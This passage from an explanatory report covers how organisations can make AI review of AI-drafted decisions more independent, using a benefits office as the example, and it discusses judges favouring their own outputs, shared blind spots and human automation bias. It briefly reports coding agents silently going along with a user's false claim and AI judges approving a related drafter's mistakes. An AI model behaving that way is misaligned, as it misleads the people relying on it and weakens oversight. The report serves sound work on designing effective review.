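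An office can't make much sense of these tests unless it knows which models it is testing, and that can be hard to find out. Litvak notes that several of the model names he used are undated labels, which providers can point to a newer version at any time. The two commercial review tools he tested showed no version, so the date of each run was the only clue to which one he had used. Ding could not recover which versions the students had used and had to repeat part of the experiment with dated versions.

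An office that calls a model directly should choose a dated version where the provider offers one. For every draft and review, it should record the date, the model it requested, and the model the service reports using. The requested and reported models can differ, and Song recorded only the requested one.

An office that buys a finished product has to ask the vendor which model it uses, because the brand may not reveal this. The contract should require the vendor to name the model and version behind each step, including the writing of any summary that the reviewer reads in place of the original documents. It should also state whether some requests go to a different model and how much notice the vendor will give before changing a model or version. Asking the chatbot isn't enough, because models can be wrong about their own identity.

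The software around a model also affects how it behaves, so knowing the model isn't enough. Parikh tested whether coding agents would silently go along with a user's false claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own coding tool and in all six in another. The office should therefore test the product as its staff use it, which it can do even if the vendor won't name the model. If the product misses 32 of the drafter's 80 planted mistakes and a rival misses 16, the office can act on that difference.

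## How an organisation can make review more independent

If an AI reviewer approves too many of the drafter's mistakes, an organisation can change the reviewer's instructions, change what information it receives, replace it with a different model, or give the job to a person. New instructions are the cheapest option. They can reduce the reviewer's favouritism towards the drafter's work, but they do little to help it catch mistakes that both models tend to miss.

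### Changing the instructions

One tested way to weaken a judge's preference for its own writing is to ask for several narrow verdicts instead of one broad one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first measured the preference in 20 models. Each model answered 100 everyday questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. The 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers, seeing each pair in both orders:

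self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer both times − share of other models' pairs where it picks a preselected answer both times

A model from the Chinese company Meituan had the largest figure, 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly marked them down, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −0.229.

The researchers then had four of the most biased models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five criteria won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% in the Meituan model, so the average drop in the other three must have been much smaller, roughly 10% to 19% depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the preference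 slightly stronger.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from splitting up the question. The paper describes the original method in one place as a single choice between two answers and in another as scoring each answer separately. If the judges originally scored the answers separately, comparing them directly may also have helped. After the change, the judges could still recognise clearly better answers, but the researchers did not report whether the judges chose correctly when the answers were close in quality.

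The benefits office's reviewer also sees only one draft, so it has no rival answer to compare. The office could instead ask the reviewer separately whether the income figure is right, whether the draft applies the correct threshold and whether any allowance is missing. That seems sensible, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. The office should retest its instructions whenever the model changes. Self-preference was 0.024 in one version of DeepSeek V3 and 0.226 in a later one.

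Many organisations give the reviewer a role, such as "sceptical auditor". A role can change what a model looks for and how readily it objects, but it can't supply a rule the model doesn't know. Suppose 60 of the drafter's 100 wrong decisions contain mistakes the reviewer can recognise, and the other 40 contain the misread income threshold, which looks correct to the reviewer. The role may help the reviewer catch more of the 60, but it doesn't give the reviewer the correct threshold for the other 40.

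| Drafts rejected | Ordinary reviewer | "Sceptical auditor" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with recognisable mistakes | 42 | 54 |
| 40 with the misread threshold | 1 | 4 |
| 900 correct drafts | 18 | 90 |

The auditor catches 58 errors instead of 43, but it rejects only a tenth of the drafts with the misread threshold, the same proportion as it rejects of correct drafts. It is stricter overall but no better at recognising that error. Roytburg and colleagues traced much apparent self-preference to questions the judge could not answer correctly itself, and calling the model an auditor doesn't give it the correct answer.

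### Changing the model

Some practitioners see no need for a different model. *Judging AI with AI*, a 2025 guide from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), says that the evaluator "can be the same LLM" that produced the text, since the evaluating model is not inherently special.

The guide is right that the same model can review its own draft, and a second attempt will catch some random slips. But it also warns that models tend to favour their own answers, and it recommends comparing different models and keeping people involved. It adds that models may be poor at evaluating content they could not have produced, which is a good reason not to rely on the drafter to check itself. The guide compares one AI judge with a human expert, but not a judge from the drafter's family with one from outside it.

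Moving to a larger model from the same family may not be enough either, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that some judges also favour their relatives. But an unrelated reviewer may be less capable. Suppose the office has to choose between these two:

| | Strong related reviewer | Weaker unrelated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in general | 90% | 75% |
| This drafter's errors caught | 55% | 70% |
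| Wrong drafts approved, of 100 | 45 | 30 |
| Correct drafts rejected, of 900 | 18 | 72 |
| Total drafts rejected | 73 | 142 |

The unrelated reviewer is better at catching this drafter's mistakes, even though a general test would favour the related one. Each month it catches 15 more mistakes but also rejects 54 more correct drafts. If staff spend 20 minutes on each rejected draft, the 69 extra rejections take 23 hours, or about an hour and a half for each extra error caught. That is probably worthwhile for an error that would have left a family without rent money, but probably not for a misspelled street name.

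More generally, the unrelated reviewer is worth its extra false alarms if:

e × (c₂ − c₁) × M > (1 − e) × (f₂ − f₁) × F

Here e is the drafter's error rate, c₁ and c₂ are the shares of its errors that the related and unrelated reviewers catch, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of correct drafts they reject. M is the benefit of catching an error, minus the cost of handling it, and F is the cost of a false alarm. In the example, M has to be more than 3.6 times F. False alarms matter more as the drafter improves. If only 1% of its decisions were wrong and the reviewers' rates stayed the same, M would have to be about 40 times F.

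The related reviewer's fall from 90% to 55% is deliberately large. In Greptile's test on code, the gap between a model's catch rate on another model's work and on its own was about nine points. If the related reviewer lost only nine points on this drafter, it would catch 81% of the errors and be the better choice on both counts. An office therefore shouldn't reject a strong reviewer just because it shares the drafter's model family. Under the sample-size formula for planted errors, an office needs about 160 errors per reviewer to distinguish a 55% catch rate from a 70% one.

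The office could also use both reviewers and have staff read any draft that either one rejects. Together, the reviewers would catch between 70 and 100 of the 100 errors, depending on how much their catches overlap, and would reject between 72 and 90 correct drafts. As with larger panels, the office can't work out the overlap from the individual catch rates, so it would have to measure it.

### When the training data lack the answer

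Changing models can't help if none of them has learned the relevant rule. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied mathematically whether someone with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They found that the answer depends on why the models fail.

Sometimes the training data lack a type of case. Suppose one benefit claim in 1,000 comes from a foster carer with an unusual allowance, and the office trains several models on the same 1,000 past claims. The chance that the data contain no such claim is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they contain none, the models may all wrongly refuse foster carers, and training more models on the same claims adds no evidence.

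With t times as much data, the chance of having no example falls to roughly e⁻ᵗ, so getting it below 1% takes about 4.6 times as much. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some problems, whatever the training method, the amount of data has to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the chance that every model fails on a particular case below γ.

Other failures come from random choices during training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Training again on the same data can help with these. Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on the chance that all k models fail on a case:

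P(all k fail) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q, which must be below one half, is the chance that one model fails on the case. ρ is an upper limit on how often the prediction would change if the training data changed but the random choices stayed the same, and is not a correlation. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, the chance that three models all fail is at most 0.3³, or 2.7%. This limit holds for at least 90% of the datasets that the office might have drawn. With the remaining datasets, all three models could be wrong for the same reason. If each model had its own independent data, the chance of three failures would be 0.1³, or 0.1%.

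Stability helps here because, if changing the data rarely changes the prediction, most mistakes must come from the random choices, and new random choices can avoid them. But methods this stable need much more data, so the researchers conclude that giving each model separate data is usually more practical. In one setting, they show that training two models on separate halves of the data gives a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all of it and using it twice. An organisation makes a similar choice when it picks a weaker but unrelated reviewer.

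These theorems concern models that learn yes-or-no decisions from a sample of cases. They don't give an error rate for commercial language models, which may share training text or descend from the same earlier model. Opening a fresh session with the same language model changes less than retraining it, because the model's knowledge stays the same. Cohen and colleagues leave it to later work to study what happens when models share a pretrained base and whether training could directly penalise models for making the same mistakes as each other.

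The office can fill some gaps in the reviewer's knowledge without training a model. If the policy manual contains the rule on foster carers, the office can give the reviewer the relevant page. The reviewer then doesn't need to have learned the rule, although it could still misread the page.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

Reviewers often receive the drafter's summary of a case because it is shorter than the file. Suppose a family's claim includes a doctor's letter that entitles them to a disability allowance, and the drafter leaves the letter out of both the summary and the decision. A reviewer from any model family that reads only the summary will find that the decision follows from the facts, because the summary contains no evidence of the mistake.

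LSEG's staff recommend giving an AI judge the source material behind an answer. They say this often doesn't happen because the judge usually comes after the main system, and rules protecting confidential data may limit what it can see. An organisation therefore has to plan the reviewer's access when it designs the system. For the benefits office, this means giving the reviewer the original claim, the supporting documents and the policy. It is better to send one claim at a time, since Gemini missed far more planted errors when it read documents in large batches.

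The reviewer should also work out its own answer before it sees the draft. Otherwise, a well-argued mistake may persuade it. The office could organise this in four steps:

1. The reviewer reads the file and the policy, then records the household's income, the threshold, any allowances and its decision.
2. An ordinary program compares each entry with the draft.
3. If anything differs, the reviewer sees the draft and can keep or withdraw its objection, giving a reason.
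4. Staff read the cases where it keeps the objection, along with a random sample of those where it withdraws it.

Comparing the drafter's and reviewer's entries one by one can reveal mistakes that comparing only their final decisions would miss. If the drafter leaves out an allowance and the reviewer misreads the income, both may refuse the claim, but their entries will differ.

Some evidence supports this order. Models wrote tests that caught more faults when they had not seen the faulty program first. But in the experiment with medical images, models that answered the question from scratch usually made the same or a compatible error.

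The office can measure the two problems separately by testing the reviewer twice on the same 100 cases, all of which have wrong drafts. The reviewer reads the draft first in one test and works from the file alone in the other. Suppose it misses 55 errors in the first test and repeats 40 of the drafts' errors in the second. Seeing the draft then accounts for about 15 of the misses, and the office could remove these by having the reviewer decide from the file before it reads the draft. The other 40 need a different model, a clearer policy or a human reviewer.

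A reviewer that works independently will also raise more false alarms if it makes careless mistakes. The third step lets it correct these, but it may also find the draft persuasive and withdraw valid objections, so staff need to check a sample of the objections it withdraws.

LSEG's staff also suggest giving the judge an expected answer, and cite research in which this brought AI verdicts much closer to human ones. But if a model from the drafter's family writes that answer, it may contain the same mistake as the draft, which would make the judge even more likely to approve the draft.

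### People who decide before reading the draft

People can bring knowledge and evidence that no model has. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether several language models would steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It scored the results automatically, but people also audited the raw data and found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) gives no count of these failures, so it shows that human checks can help but not how much.

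A person who reads an AI draft first may defer to it, a tendency known as automation bias. The risk is probably greater when the draft is fluent, the deadline is close and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. For example, people were asked to justify disagreeing with the deregulation tool proposed for HUD. An office could instead require a written reason for a random share of approvals.

The ICML experiment, in which limited use of AI barely changed review scores, is only partly reassuring. Those reviewers still had to judge the papers themselves, whereas a caseworker who checks a finished decision can simply accept it.

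Suppose the drafter gets 100 claims wrong, and a caseworker working alone would decide 80 of them correctly. If reading the draft first leads the caseworker to accept half of those 80 mistakes, they catch only 40. Deciding before reading the draft should help, but only if the caseworker keeps their correct answers after reading it. The office should therefore record both the first and the final decision. If 80 of the first decisions are right but only 65 of the final ones are, the caseworker has let 15 errors through by deferring to the draft.

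Reviewers need more time if they decide each claim before seeing the AI's draft. If a full decision takes 20 minutes and checking a draft takes five, deciding all 1,000 of a month's claims first would take about 333 hours instead of 83. Deciding a random 10% first and checking the rest normally would take about 108 hours. The office would catch fewer errors than if staff decided every claim first, but it would still learn how far they defer to the drafts.

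An organisation can also test whether staff catch more or fewer errors when they decide a case before seeing the model's draft. It would take cases with planted errors and randomly choose which ones staff decide before seeing the draft and which they decide after. If the true catch rates are 40% and 80%, about 20 errors in each group will usually be enough to detect the difference, provided they are spread across many caseworkers. A smaller difference would need a larger test. Staff can also miss the same errors as the model, so someone outside the team should provide the correct answers.

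### What the rules require

US banks have long had staff check the statistical models they use to set prices and estimate losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking regulators, replaces the 2011 version and recommends "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to get changes made.

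The regulators recommend clear accountability for conflicts of interest in validation, for example when the group that builds a model and the group that validates it have different incentives. They do not require validation to be free of such conflicts. They also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors do not criticise banks merely for not following it.

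A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a bank that uses one language model to write a loan assessment and another from the same family to approve it, but the regulators still expect the bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management.

The guidance is still useful because the regulators advise banks to consider risk across all their models, including any reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. Two copies of a language model can share every assumption, even without the conflicts of interest that rival departments or bonuses can create. The regulators also recommend comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. The benefits office could do this by checking decisions against appeals and tax records.

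In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes it as preliminary, voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to the draft, as summarised by Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, these tests work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well on subjective tasks or those involving people. Neither the announcement nor Smith's summary mentions any rule on which model should act as judge.

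The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI testing bodies, published its guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It recommends checking an AI judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, testing it for bias and considering whether to use several judges. It also advises evaluators to keep the judge's logs and record the model version. It doesn't require the judge to come from a different family than the model under test. The guidance is mainly for outside testers who measure what models can do, not for offices that approve individual decisions.

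Testing a reviewer on a representative sample is a good start, but a reviewer can score well overall and still do poorly on less common kinds of cases. In LSEG's test, an AI judge agreed with an expert on 80 of 100 chatbot replies. It correctly identified 27 of the 30 irrelevant replies but only 9 of the 17 that were somewhat relevant. If the drafter's errors are rare, an office also needs to add known errors to the sample and report the results for them separately.

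The international guidance also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human verdicts to correct a large number of automated ones:

corrected error rate = reviewer's rate on all drafts + (experts' rate on the sample − reviewer's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI reviewer marks 5% of 10,000 drafts as wrong. In a random sample of 500 of those drafts, it marks 4% as wrong and experts mark 9%. The corrected rate is 5 + (9 − 4), or 10%. This gives the organisation a better estimate of how many decisions are wrong, even if the reviewer shares the drafter's blind spots. But it doesn't identify the wrong decisions outside the sample, so the people affected by them still need a reviewer that can catch those errors.

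In its comments on the NIST draft, NFHA pointed out that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which breaks the whole testing process. It asked NIST to require a documented plan for replacing the judge in high-stakes uses. The same problem can affect any reviewer an organisation chooses. If the benefits office has already tested a second reviewer on the drafter's mistakes, it won't have to choose a replacement in a hurry.
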